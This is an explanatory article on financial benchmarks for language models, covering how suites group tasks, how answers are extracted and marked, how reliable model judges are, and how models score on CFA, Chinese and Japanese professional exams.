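# Benchmarks for financial language models: tests of knowledge, extraction, calculation and compliance

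## What financial benchmarks test and how they are divided

A financial benchmark is a fixed set of questions and tasks for measuring how well large language models handle finance. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Kensho, the AI arm of the data company S&P Global, runs a public ranking of such models. It says the ranking's uses include tracking a model during training, checking a product's reliability and deciding which model to buy.

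A benchmark is made up of items, each consisting of a question or task and whatever a marker needs to judge the answer. *BizBench* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Krumdick and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example: A project costs $500 today and will pay $500 in year five and $500 in year ten. At a discount rate of 10%, what is its net present value, to the nearest dollar? Net present value is what the later payments are worth today, minus the initial outlay. The payment in year five is worth 500/1.1⁵, about $310, and the payment in year ten is worth 500/1.1¹⁰, about $193. Together they exceed the outlay by about $3, so the reference answer, meaning the answer counted as correct, is $3.

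The model receives each item through a test setup, which includes the wording of the prompt, limits on length, any tools the model may use, and the software that sends the question and collects the reply. The answer then has to be extracted from the reply. *Finance Language Model Evaluation (FLaME)* (Matlin, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate language model to do this before computing any score. The score is often the share of items the model got right. Kensho's ranking has 131 questions on financial knowledge, so each counts for about three quarters of a percentage point within that category. Kensho lets entrants prompt their models however they like and collects only the outputs, so its ranking reflects both the models and how entrants prompted them.

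Most current financial benchmarks are suites of several datasets or tasks that their developers report together. Developers usually sort the tasks into families, each meant to test one kind of ability, such as extracting information from documents or calculating.

### Why finance has its own tests

Figures in finance have to be right because other figures depend on them. *FinMaster* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a small error can pass into a company's reports and lead to costly decisions.

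A model also has to find the right figure among many wrong ones, much as an analyst who wants one division's revenue for one quarter has to pick it out of a report that covers every division. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues found that the items they adapted from FinQA, a dataset of questions on earnings reports, contain about 200 numerals each on average, while the solutions need fewer than three arithmetic operations. These items use only excerpts from reports, and a whole annual report is far longer.

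Financial law also varies by country. *SuperCLUE-Fin* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese-language suite for the Chinese market, instructs markers to accept only the Chinese interpretation where Chinese and foreign standards differ. A model could therefore lose marks for correctly describing American practice.

Financial benchmarks overlap with general ones more than some makers suggest. MMLU, a large general collection of multiple-choice exam questions, has sections on professional accounting, microeconomics and business ethics, and 459 of the 877 questions in BizBench's main knowledge test come from them. Kensho draws its own knowledge questions from the same pool. *The FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless justifies its suite partly on the grounds that general benchmarks such as MMLU do not extend to finance.

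### From single datasets to suites

The early datasets each covered a narrow range of work. *CNFinBench* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) begins its history with FiQA (2018), in which models judged the sentiment of financial text and answered questions about opinions. FinQA and TAT-QA, both from 2021, added questions involving numbers. Financial professionals wrote FinQA's 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large companies listed in the US. TAT-QA's 16,552 questions are about passages that mix text with tables, and range from copying a phrase to comparison and arithmetic. ConvFinQA (2022) put such questions into a conversation, and DocFinQA (2024) applied them to long documents.

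The next benchmarks combined several datasets. FLUE (2022) has six, by Matlin and colleagues' count. FLARE, the benchmark of the PIXIU project, followed in 2023. Matlin and colleagues, who count only core language datasets, find nine in it, while Xie and colleagues credit PIXIU with fifteen, five of them for forecasting. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025) lists the six tasks that had become customary by then: sentiment analysis, text classification, identifying the names of people and organizations, question answering, predicting stock movements, and summarizing.

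FinBen was much larger, with 35 datasets covering 23 tasks in its February 2024 draft. Xie and colleagues published a version at the NeurIPS conference later that year with 42 datasets, 24 tasks and eight "aspects": information extraction, textual analysis, question answering, text generation, risk management, forecasting, decision-making, and bilingual tests in English and Spanish. The list does not follow a single principle, because the first seven aspects are things a model does and the eighth is a choice of languages.

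The sorting was not stable either. The February draft used three levels of difficulty inspired by a psychological theory of human intelligence. Extraction represented associative memory, forecasting represented fluid intelligence, and stock trading, at the top level, represented general intelligence. The draft classed credit card fraud detection as forecasting, along with predicting whether a share would rise. *MultiFinBen* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a later suite that borrows its task categories from FinBen, puts the same fraud dataset, with the same transactions and labels, under risk management.

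### The six families of SuperCLUE-Fin

SuperCLUE-Fin dates from April 2024. It has more than a thousand questions, most of them open-ended and with a follow-up, and Xu and colleagues divide them into 25 tasks in six families:

- Financial fundamentals (ten tasks), named after professions and qualifications: funds, securities, banking, insurance, futures, economist, actuary, financial planner, tax accountant and certified public accountant.
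- Financial information extraction and analysis (three tasks): summarizing documents, extracting information from them, and judging sentiment.
- Mathematical calculation and logical analysis (two tasks, one for each half of the name).
- Financial compliance and risk management (two tasks): applying China's financial rules, and spotting the risks in a piece of business and proposing controls.
- Investment research (six tasks): analysis of the economy, of stocks, of markets and of industries, reviews of companies, and comments on financial reports.
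- Investment advice (two tasks): answering general questions from investors, and analyzing funds.

Xu and colleagues call fundamentals, extraction and calculation "basic capabilities", and compliance, research and advice "applied capabilities". They give each group its own letter grade. The split reflects the idea that knowing finance differs from using it, which seems right, and a firm choosing a model would want to know about both.

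The sample questions only loosely follow the split between fundamentals and applied work. One actuary question gives a claim rate, an average claim and an expected rise in the rate, and the model must say how the insurer should adjust its premium. This question is classed under fundamentals but requires calculation, and actuary is the only one of the ten qualifications that markers also score for mathematical ability. The financial planner sample, on making a portfolio more resilient to risk, is something a client might ask an adviser. On the applied side, the compliance sample begins with a question about the regulatory policies on high-frequency trading, which a model can answer from memory. So when a model's applied grade is lower than its basic grade, some of the gap may come from how Xu and colleagues classified their questions.

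### Other ways of cutting the field

Kensho's *Finance Fundamentals* has 600 questions in three categories: domain knowledge, quantity extraction and quantitative reasoning. The categories come from BizBench, in which Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues treat knowledge and extraction as skills needed for the harder task of solving a whole problem. Every answer is a number or a choice from a list, so marking requires no judgment, but the benchmark doesn't test open-ended work such as giving advice.

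Ding and colleagues designed CNFinBench around a different concern, that a capable model might still break the rules. They first divided it into three parts, which were capability, compliance and risk control, and safety. The safety part covers resistance to users who push for something improper. They later reorganized the suite around expertise, autonomy and integrity. Autonomy covers work that a model carries out as an agent, using tools over many steps. Nearly everything in Kensho's three categories would fit under expertise.

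Peng and colleagues object to building benchmarks from whatever datasets exist. By their count, eight of FinBen's 36 datasets test textual analysis, and models score above 60% on seven of those without worked examples, which raises the overall average. MultiFinBen therefore sorts candidate datasets by modality (text, images or audio), language, task and difficulty, and keeps one for each combination, 34 in all. Difficulty is based on the average score of two reference models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Datasets are easy above 60, hard below 20 and medium in between. If several datasets fit the same combination, MultiFinBen keeps the one on which the two models' scores differ most.

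This rule is clear, but the tiers reflect what two models from 2024 could do, so they will become outdated. They can also differ from human judgment. Financial professionals wrote the PolyFiQA-Easy dataset as the simpler of a pair, but it is in the hard tier. Its companion, PolyFiQA-Expert, uses the same kinds of reports and news, yet Peng and colleagues classify PolyFiQA-Easy as question answering and PolyFiQA-Expert as text generation.

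The last column of the table below shows which category in each suite would include one common task, computing a ratio from an annual report.

| Suite | What the division follows | Families | Place of a ratio computed from an annual report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperCLUE-Fin, by Xu and colleagues | Kind of work, basic or applied | Fundamentals; extraction and analysis; calculation and logic; compliance and risk; investment research; investment advice | Unclear: documents belong to extraction, and the sample calculations supply the figures |
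| FinBen, by Xie and colleagues | Kind of language task, plus a language setting | Extraction; textual analysis; question answering; text generation; risk management; forecasting; decision-making; bilingual | Question answering |
| Finance Fundamentals, by Kensho | Parts of solving a numerical problem | Domain knowledge; quantity extraction; quantitative reasoning | Quantitative reasoning |
| CNFinBench, by Ding and colleagues | Ability as against conduct | Expertise; autonomy; integrity (earlier: capability; compliance and risk control; safety) | Capability, in the same group as information extraction |
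| MultiFinBen, by Peng and colleagues | Modality, language, task and difficulty | Three modalities; five languages, alone and combined; seven tasks; three tiers | Question answering, medium or hard |

Other benchmarks are divided differently. *QuantEval* (2026) tests knowledge, quantitative reasoning and the coding of trading strategies. *XFinBench* (Zhang, Cao and Liao) separates five capabilities, including temporal reasoning and scenario planning. *VisFinEval* (Liu, Guo and colleagues) follows the structure of a financial firm: front office (clients and trading), middle office (risk control) and back office (settlement and records).

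Finance is typical of AI in this respect. *RepBench* (2026) draws on 13,427 benchmark papers from every field of AI and, after removing duplicates, lists 9,576 concepts that the papers report measuring.

### One ratio, several families

EBITDA margin, a common measure of profitability, is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization as a percentage of revenue. To calculate it from an annual report, a model has to know the formula and find six figures: net income, interest expense, taxes, depreciation, amortization and revenue. It then adds the first five and divides by revenue. If the five add up to $120 million and revenue is $600 million, the margin is 20%. A model that mistakenly uses the previous year's depreciation can get the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct.

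Kensho classifies the whole problem as quantitative reasoning. Finding the depreciation figure alone would be quantity extraction, and recalling the formula alone would be domain knowledge. Ding and colleagues group tasks differently. They built questions on 400 annual and quarterly reports of Chinese listed companies, including questions about changes in margins and about leverage ratios, which compare a company's debt with its equity or assets. They put these questions in a group called business understanding and analysis, along with the extraction of events and names. Their group with "computation" in its title includes drafting investment advice and summarizing filings, the documents that companies must submit to regulators.

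The same dataset can also change family from one suite to the next. In FNXL, a model tags the numbers in financial documents with labels from a list of 2,794. Xie and colleagues' February draft has it under numerical understanding, beside FinQA. Matlin and colleagues have it under information retrieval, and keep FinQA under question answering. Even a whole suite looks different from outside. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues count three extraction tasks among BizBench's eight, whereas Xie and colleagues, describing BizBench in their comparison of benchmarks, count one among nine. (They were writing a month before the latest revision of BizBench, which may explain part of the difference.)

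The distinction between extraction and calculation matters because the model that does better on one can do worse on the other. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues took two sets of questions from TAT-QA, one where the answer is a number to copy from the passage and one where the model must write a short program that computes the answer from a table. Llama 2 7B, a small general model from Meta, got 83% of the copying questions right, and StarCoder, a model trained on program code, got 75%. On the questions that needed a program, StarCoder got 70% and Llama 37%. Both models are old, and some of StarCoder's lead must come from programming skill, which has little to do with finance. A "quantitative reasoning" score from a suite that requires programs therefore measures programming too.

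Two extraction scores from different suites may therefore measure very different things, and so may two calculation scores. Models can be compared safely only on the same items under the same test setup. Broader labels do not solve this problem. *BizCompass* (2026) classifies earlier benchmarks by the knowledge they cover, the work they involve and the form of their questions. It gives the same three labels (finance, analysis and open questions) to FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceBench, a set of questions on US company filings. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) examines FinanceBench question by question and finds that, of the 141 usable public questions, 53 need a single figure from a filing and 64 need a calculation.

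## How a single answer is marked

A model rarely replies with the answer alone. If an item asks for a profit margin, the reply may be three paragraphs of working, with the figure near the end. The marker has to find the final answer and then decide whether it is right. A model can lose marks at either step for reasons that have little to do with finance.

### Finding the answer in the reply

In FLaME, Matlin and colleagues first have the tested model write its reply, then extract the answer to be marked in a separate step. For FinQA, they ask the model to repeat its final answer at the end, which makes the answer easier to find. They describe the extraction step both as a separate language model and as rules that search for fixed patterns of text. On the project page, Georgia Tech's *FLaME*, they mention only the patterns.

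Whether a rule or a language model extracts the answer matters when a reply contains more than the answer. If the reply is "The margin was 12.4%, up from 11% in 2023," a rule that picks the last number would return 2023. A language model would probably return 12.4%, but it can also extract the wrong figure, and the tested model then loses the mark.

Some replies contain no usable answer. A benchmark can count such a reply as wrong, leave it out, or assign it a random label. According to Matlin and colleagues, earlier work on FinEntity, a dataset in which models find companies in news text and judge the sentiment towards each, often assigned random labels. With three possible sentiments, a random label is right about a third of the time, so unreadable replies still get some credit. Matlin and colleagues also require an exact match on the company, so they give an unreadable reply no credit.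 Llama 2 13B Chat answered some classification items with just "Sure.", and they left that model out of their main results.

An answer can also be marked wrong because of its formatting. In Banking77, a model sorts customers' questions into 77 categories, each with a fixed label. A model that writes a label with hyphens where the list has underscores gets no credit, even if it chose the right category. This is fair if the label goes to software that routes questions, since the hyphens would cause an error there too, but less fair if a person will read it.

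A very low score can be a sign of formatting trouble. In FLaME, QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from Alibaba, scored 0.685 out of 1 on finding people, places and organizations in financial news. It scored 0.005 on FinEntity, which requires a structured list that includes the position of every name. The model can evidently recognize a company's name, so most of that gap probably comes from the format.

### Choices and numbers

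Multiple-choice items are the easiest to mark. Matlin and colleagues print the lettered options after the question and ask for the correct one. The main risk is that a model favors one position in the list. If C is correct for 40% of the items, a model that always answers C scores 40% whatever the questions are. Shuffling the options lowers that score to about 25% when there are four of them. A stricter method is to ask each question twice, with the options in a different order, and give credit only if both answers are correct. A model that guesses at random each time then gets credit for about one item in sixteen.

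Numbers are harder, because one value can take many forms. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer after an agreed clean-up, and the clean-up decides a great deal. Suppose the reference answer is 12.4%:

| Model's answer | Rule 1: same characters | Rule 2: same value after converting units | Rule 3: within 0.05 percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.4% | Right | Right | Right |
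| 0.124 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 12.37% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

All three answers could come from the same correct calculation. A model that gave one answer of each kind across three such questions would score 33%, 67% or 100%, depending on the marking rule.

Matlin and colleagues report that an answer of "34.81%" to a FinQA question was marked wrong because the reference answer was "34.8%". They say they reduce such mismatches by standardizing formats and ignoring minor decimal differences, and that they use a model judge (a language model that marks answers) for the cases that remain.

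A tolerance also lets some wrong answers through. If the reference is revenue of $600 million, a tolerance of 1% accepts anything from $594 million to $606 million, which may include the figure for a different quarter. When the answer is a percentage, the benchmark should specify whether the tolerance is relative or in percentage points. For a reference of 12.4%, a relative tolerance of 1% allows a difference of about 0.12 percentage points, while a tolerance of one percentage point accepts anything from 11.4% to 13.4%. If a model answers "12.4" without a percent sign and the benchmark stores the reference as 0.124, a strict marker will treat the answer as wrong by a factor of 100. A marker that accepts both forms will also accept an answer that is actually wrong by a factor of 100.

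When an item asks for a point on a scale, the mark depends on the size of the error. FiQA asks for a sentiment score between −1 and 1, and FLaME squares the difference between the model's score and the reference. The best model's average squared error was 0.100, and rounding explains almost none of it. Matlin and colleagues list an answer of 0.512 against a reference of 0.51 as an example of how mismatched decimals raise the error, but the squared error in that example is only 0.000004.

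### Lists of extracted items

When the answer is a list, it can be partly right. Suppose a filing names ten subsidiaries and a model returns eight names, six of them correct. Precision is the share of returned items that are right, here 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the right items that the model returned, here 6/10 or 0.60. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

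F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high F1 by being very cautious or by returning everything. FLaME's results on NumClaim show both extremes. In this test, models pick out sentences that make a claim about the future or the unknown rather than report a fact. DeepSeek's 67B model flagged only claims (precision 1.00) but found 8% of them, for an F1 of 0.15. Databricks's DBRX found all of them by flagging nearly every sentence, which gave it a precision of 0.19 and an F1 of 0.32.

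The order reverses under plain accuracy, the share of sentences classified correctly, with DeepSeek at 83% and DBRX at 22%. The figures imply that only about 18% of the sentences are claims, so a model that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of about 82%. F1 is clearly the better measure here, but it gives precision and recall equal weight, which doesn't suit every job. As Matlin and colleagues point out, someone screening for money laundering may care more about recall.

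Matlin and colleagues also define "accuracy" differently for different datasets in FLaME. For FinEntity, it is the number of matches divided by the number of reference items, which is recall. For FNXL, the dataset of numbers with accounting labels, it is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. The subsidiaries example would get 0.60 under the first definition and 6/(10 + 8 − 6), or 0.50, under the second.

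All these scores also depend on what counts as a match. In FinEntity, a model must get both the company and the sentiment right. If it finds the company but misjudges the sentiment, its precision falls because the entry is wrong, and its recall falls because the correct entry is missing. FLaME does not score the position of the name in the text, although the prompt asks for it. A stricter marker could fail the same answer if the position it gave for the start of the name was one character too early.

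### Rubrics and model judges

These methods don't work for summaries or explanations, which can be correct in many different wordings. One automatic option is BERTScore, which FLaME uses for summaries. It converts each word in the answer and the reference into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, and computes precision, recall and F1 from the similarities. BERTScore tolerates paraphrase but separates models poorly. On EDTSum, where the reference summary is a news article's headline, all 23 models in FLaME's main results scored between 0.804 and 0.818. It can also miss the errors that matter most in finance, since "profit rose" and "profit fell" are similar phrases.

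A rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking an open answer, addresses the content more directly. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, a benchmark of questions about US company filings, have a language model draw three to five key points from each reference answer. A model judge then marks each key point as present, partial, missing or incorrect in the tested model's answer, and gives the whole answer one of four labels:

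- **Correct:** it covers all the key points and contradicts nothing in the reference.
- **Partial:** it covers some key points and makes no errors, but leaves out something essential.
- **Incorrect:** it addresses the question but contradicts the reference.
- **Failure:** it is empty, off-topic or about the wrong thing.

One item asks how Eagle Materials, a maker of building materials, and Veracyte, which sells diagnostic tests, described the effects of COVID-19 in their risk disclosures for 2020. One key point is that Eagle Materials described a potential, indirect risk from lower demand for construction. Another is that Veracyte described harm that had already happened because patients postponed procedures. An answer that covered Veracyte but not Eagle Materials would be marked partial. An answer that claimed Eagle Materials had already been harmed would be marked incorrect, even if everything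 it said about Veracyte was right.

The headline score counts only correct answers, so a partial answer scores the same as a failed one. This standard is demanding even for human experts. When they answered the 2,500 questions that compare companies, 370 of their answers were marked partial. Some of the experts were probably careless, but some key points may also require more than a competent analyst would think to include.

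The marking is also lenient about extra statements. The judges see the reference answer and the key points but not the filing itself, so they can't tell whether an extra statement is true. Jiang and colleagues therefore instruct them to penalize only direct contradictions. An answer that covers every key point and adds an invented figure can still be marked correct, provided the reference doesn't mention that figure. This seems a serious gap in finance, where a reader might act on the invented figure.

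*SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025), a set of 565 expert-written questions on filings, uses a simpler scale of 0 for incorrect, 1 for partially correct and 2 for correct. One question asks how the chipmaker NVIDIA's interest coverage ratio (operating income divided by interest expense) changed from 2023 to 2024. The reference answer is a rise from 16.1 to 128.3. Each model receives two overall scores. The first counts only fully correct answers, and the second also gives half credit for partially correct ones. GPT-4o got 0.69 on the first and 0.79 on the second for the same answers.

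### Several judges, or one judge several times

A model judge can mark the same answer differently on different runs. Ben Yoash and colleagues had GPT-4o mark 124 answers five times each with the same prompt. All five marks agreed for 85.5% of the answers, and they never differed by more than one point on the rest. The researchers had picked answers on which automatic judges tended to disagree, so GPT-4o would probably be more consistent on the full set.

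They then add up the five marks. A total of 6 or more earns a 2, a total of 4 or 5 earns a 1, and anything lower earns a 0. Since the marks for an answer never spread further than one point, a single 2 among four 1s is enough for full marks, while it takes two 0s among three 1s to bring an answer down to 0. (Ben Yoash and colleagues write that a single 0 is enough, but that doesn't follow from their thresholds.)

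Fin-RATE uses three judges: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. Jiang and colleagues convert the judges' labels to numbers (failure 0, incorrect 1, partial 3, correct 5), take a weighted average and convert the result back to a label. On questions that compare companies or follow one company over time, GPT-5 has 0.74 of the weight, enough to overrule the other two. If GPT-5 judges an answer correct and the other two judge it incorrect, the average is 0.74 × 5 + 0.26 × 1, or 3.96. This rounds to 4, so the answer is marked correct.

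### Checking judges against people

*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the later account of CNFinBench, also uses model judges to assess 22 models, with rubrics written for particular tasks. Researchers usually test such judges by having people mark some of the same answers and checking how closely the marks agree.

One common measure, Cohen's kappa, shows how far two markers agree beyond what chance would produce:

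κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when most answers get the same mark. If a judge and an expert each pass 80% of answers at random, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of them. At that pass rate, a kappa of 0.74 means they agree on about 92% of answers. If each passes only half, the same kappa means they agree on about 87%. So even with a kappa of 0.74, which is good agreement, the judge and the expert can mark one answer in eight differently, and that is a lot when two models' scores are only a few points apart.

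Another measure, rank correlation, shows how closely two judges agree on the order of answers. If one judge gives three answers 9, 8 and 7 and another gives them 6, 5 and 4, the correlation is 1, the maximum, even though the second judge scored each answer three points lower. A high rank correlation is therefore better evidence for a ranking of models than for any particular score.

In SECQUE, when the combined GPT-4o judge gave full marks, the experts agreed about 90% of the time. Across all three marks, it matched the experts on only 75% of answers, mainly because it was worse at telling partially correct answers from incorrect ones. The 124 answers were a difficult sample, which lowers these figures compared with the full set, but Ben Yoash and colleagues also chose their thresholds on the same answers, which raises them.

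Jiang and colleagues compared their judges' marks with human marks on 4,500 answers. The weighted panel's agreement with the human marks ranged from 88.8% to 90.5%, depending on the type of question. On the two types where GPT-5 has most of the weight, adding the other judges raised agreement by less than half a percentage point over GPT-5 alone. On questions about a single passage, the panel beat the best single judge by 4.5 points. Jiang and colleagues tuned the weights on the same answers, but this probably inflates the agreement only a little, because they had just three weights to tune and 1,500 answers of each type.

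The choice of judge can matter more than the number of judges. When Ben Yoash and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, agreement with the experts across the three marks fell from 75% to about 52%. The smaller model was too harsh, giving full marks to fewer than half of the answers that the experts considered fully correct. FLaME's question-answering scores therefore call for some caution, since Matlin and colleagues used another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. Its task is easier, though, because it mostly compares one number with another.

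### Length, style and family

A judge might also give higher marks to long answers, fluent answers, or answers from its own family of models. A rough check of SECQUE's results suggests that its judge doesn't simply reward length. When Ben Yoash and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, replies averaged 437 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 283 under the basic prompt, but six of the seven models scored lower and the seventh gained a single point. All seven also scored lower with a prompt that produced replies of about 152 tokens, though short replies may leave out things the reference contains.

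Fluency is harder to isolate, because an unclear answer is often also wrong. Fin-RATE's judges rate clarity separately on a five-point scale, which may reduce the effect of style on the main label.

Family bias is the most worrying of the three in Fin-RATE, because all three judges, or close relatives of them, are also among the models tested. A version of GPT-5 with web search came first on both types of question where GPT-5 has 0.74 of the weight. That could be favoritism, or GPT-5 could just be the best model. The results on the remaining type of question are somewhat reassuring, because DeepSeek-V3.2 has 0.70 of the weight there and marked only about a fifth of its own answers correct, a much lower share than many other models received. A more direct test would be to compare the judges' marks with people's separately for each model's answers, as Ben Yoash and colleagues do. They also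 found that Llama 3.3 70B, from a different company, was almost as good as GPT-4o at recognizing fully correct answers, so using a judge from outside the tested families need not make the marking much less accurate.

A judge's agreement with experts can't reveal errors that both make. In SECQUE, the experts and the judge compared each answer with the same reference. If the reference for NVIDIA had used the wrong interest expense, both would have rejected a correct answer, and the case would have counted as evidence that the judge was reliable. Reference answers written by models add to this risk, since a judge from the same family may make the same errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote Fin-RATE's candidate questions and answers and helped to screen them, and people then checked every item and recalculated the numbers. The same model later marked answers to the benchmark. Language models also drafted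 70% of CNFinBench's items. The best protection is to have some experts mark answers against the filing itself, without seeing the reference.

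## Tests of financial knowledge

Tests of financial knowledge avoid many of these marking problems by using questions from professional exams, which are mostly multiple choice and come with an answer key. Examiners have also already decided what a practitioner should know. Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) point out in *JFinBench* that experts write these questions to distinguish people's levels of competence.

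Several benchmarks draw on the exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification for investment professionals. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mock exams that follow the usual structure. Level I has 180 separate questions on basic knowledge, each with three options. Level II has 88 questions in groups of four, each group about one case. Level III is half multiple choice and half written answers, mostly about managing portfolios.

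Researchers can only approximate an exam's pass mark. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), the share of correct answers a CFA candidate needs depends on how hard that version of the exam is. Patel and colleagues use fixed estimates from earlier work, which for Level I are 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic. A model that "passes the CFA" in a research paper has reached an estimated pass mark of this kind on mock questions.

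### From exam paper to benchmark item

Exam questions need some editing before they can be used as benchmark items. For *CFinBench*, a large Chinese set, Nie, Yan and colleagues (2024) collected mock exams, removed duplicates and gave every single-answer question exactly four options, deleting surplus wrong ones at random. They also had GPT-4 reword questions so that a model could not simply recall them. One question describes a company whose articles call for nine directors but which has only five left on April 25, 2015. The correct option was originally to hold a shareholders' meeting by June 25. In the reworded version, the deadline is "within two months after April 25" and the correct option is last instead of first.

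A question from the May 2026 exam for Japanese public accountants, which Sugiura and colleagues use, shows what such items demand. It has four statements, abridged here:

- (a) Consolidated accounts may follow American standards or either of two versions of the international standards, as well as Japanese ones.
- (b) A company may draw up temporary financial statements, but profit up to their date may not count toward what it can distribute.
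- (c) One type of interim consolidated statements must include a statement of changes in equity and a cash flow statement.
- (d) Companies that use the international standards must supply the equivalent of certain supplementary schedules.

The candidate has to choose the correct one of six possible pairs. The answer is (a) and (c). Anyone who knows that (a) is true and (b) is false has only two pairs left and a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

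Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, chose (a) and (d) in two of three runs and gave no answer in the third. It had relied on rules that an amendment changed in March 2026, two months after the knowledge cutoff Anthropic gives for the model. With web search, it found the current rules and answered correctly in all three runs. Its failure came from missing a recent change in the law rather than from misunderstanding accounts.

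### The Chinese exams

*FinEval* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is an older Chinese benchmark suite, now mainly of historical interest. Its knowledge section has 4,661 multiple-choice questions on 34 subjects, taken from mock exams and textbooks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on this section, with 73.9%. On a sample of the questions, three financial experts averaged 84.9% and three undergraduates with no financial training averaged 35.1%. The comparison probably favours the people, because the questions chosen for them were relatively easy, while the scores listed for the models are identical to those on the main test.

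CFinBench, released in June 2024, has 99,100 questions. The best score was 60.16%, from Yi1.5-34B, a Chinese model, and GPT-4 got about 55%. Nie and colleagues took these scores as a sign that the benchmark was hard, but the test setup also made it harder. Replies were limited to 64 tokens, which left models almost no room to work through a problem. Questions with several right answers counted for 40% of the score, and a model got no credit for one if it picked any wrong option.

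*Financial Intelligence and Reasoning Evaluation* (FIRE), published by Zhang, Wu and colleagues in February 2026, is the best guide to current performance on exams like these. It collects about 14,000 questions from 14 qualifications, including several that the older sets also cover. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 91.4%. XuanYuan 4.0 averaged 92.2%, though its developer, the Chinese company Du Xiaoman, also helped to make the benchmark. The questions and setup differ from CFinBench's, so the rise from 60% to 92% does not measure progress, but it seems safe to assume that today's models would score far above 60% on CFinBench too.

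A model's scores can differ widely between countries' exams, so a firm that reads only the average could easily pick the wrong model for its own market. GPT-5.2 got 91.7% on the CFA questions and 78.2% on those for Chinese public accountants. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's smaller open model, got 85.8% and 54.9%. Doubao Seed 1.6, a Chinese model, got 92.0% and 93.1%.

### Do harder exams still separate models?

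ChatGPT failed the first two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam in 2023. By December 2025, Patel and colleagues had found that all six reasoning models they tested passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I, and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II. Level III was harder, with a best multiple-choice score of 86.4%. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0% on the Level III written answers, but a language model graded them.

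Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues (2026), in *FINESSE-Bench*, tested this difference between levels on a wider range of models. Their suite, from May 2026, has 3,993 questions in eight parts. Three parts imitate the CFA levels and two imitate exams in technical analysis, which is the study of price charts. The others are two sets of trading problems and a set of Russian olympiad questions. These are some of the results on the CFA-style parts:

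| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 92% | 82% |
| GLM-5 | 89% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 89% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 66% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 70% | 65% |

All 31 models in the main results did worse on Level 3 than on Level 1. Level 3 questions are also about eleven times as long, so some of the drop may come from having more to read. Length can't fully explain the drop for the strongest models, because Level 2 questions are nearly as long as Level 3 questions and several models did slightly better on Level 2 than on Level 1. GPT-5.4 scored 14 points lower on Level 1 than GPT-5.2, an older model from the same company. A problem with the setup seems likelier than a loss of basic financial knowledge.

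A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top and it no longer separates them. Stanishevskii and colleagues look for saturation by measuring the share of questions that every model gets right. The share was 46% for the older dataset TAT-QA, 13% for their Level 1 and 1% for their Level 3. But this measure depends heavily on the weakest models in the sample. The top four models on Level 1 scored between 88.6% and 89.8%. With 1,069 questions, the margin of error on each score is about two points either way, so these scores are weak evidence of which of the four knows most.

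FINESSE-Bench helps expose models that have specialized too narrowly. Fin-R1, a small model trained for financial reasoning, averaged 86% on three older public datasets, including TAT-QA, but 56.5% on the benchmark's exam-style parts.

### JFinBench

Sugiura and colleagues built JFinBench, published in November 2026, from six Japanese exams held between May and August of that year. Of its 321 items, 193 are multiple choice, and the rest ask for short answers, completed forms or essays. Using recent exams keeps the benchmark in line with current law, and each prompt states the date of the law to apply.

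Twelve models were run three times each, at first without tools. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six exam scores. The table shows the two highest-scoring models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download).

| Exam | Items | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public accountant, first stage | 93 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 84.2% |
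| Tax accountant | 40 | 79.4% | 73.7% | 48.1% |
| Financial planner | 65 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 87.7% |
| Bank counter services | 66 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| Nissho bookkeeping | 24 | 100.0% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Zensho bookkeeping | 33 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| Overall, without tools | 321 | 95.8% | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Overall, with tools | 321 | 96.4% | 97.3% | 92.9% |

The two leading models have nearly saturated five of the six exams, as Sugiura and colleagues acknowledge. Only the tax exam leaves much room for improvement, and it accounts for about four fifths of the marks that Fable 5 lost. It consists entirely of essays and long forms, and its answer key comes from a preparatory school. Essays lose marks for each point they omit from the school's answer, so a score of 79% may partly reflect a difference in emphasis.

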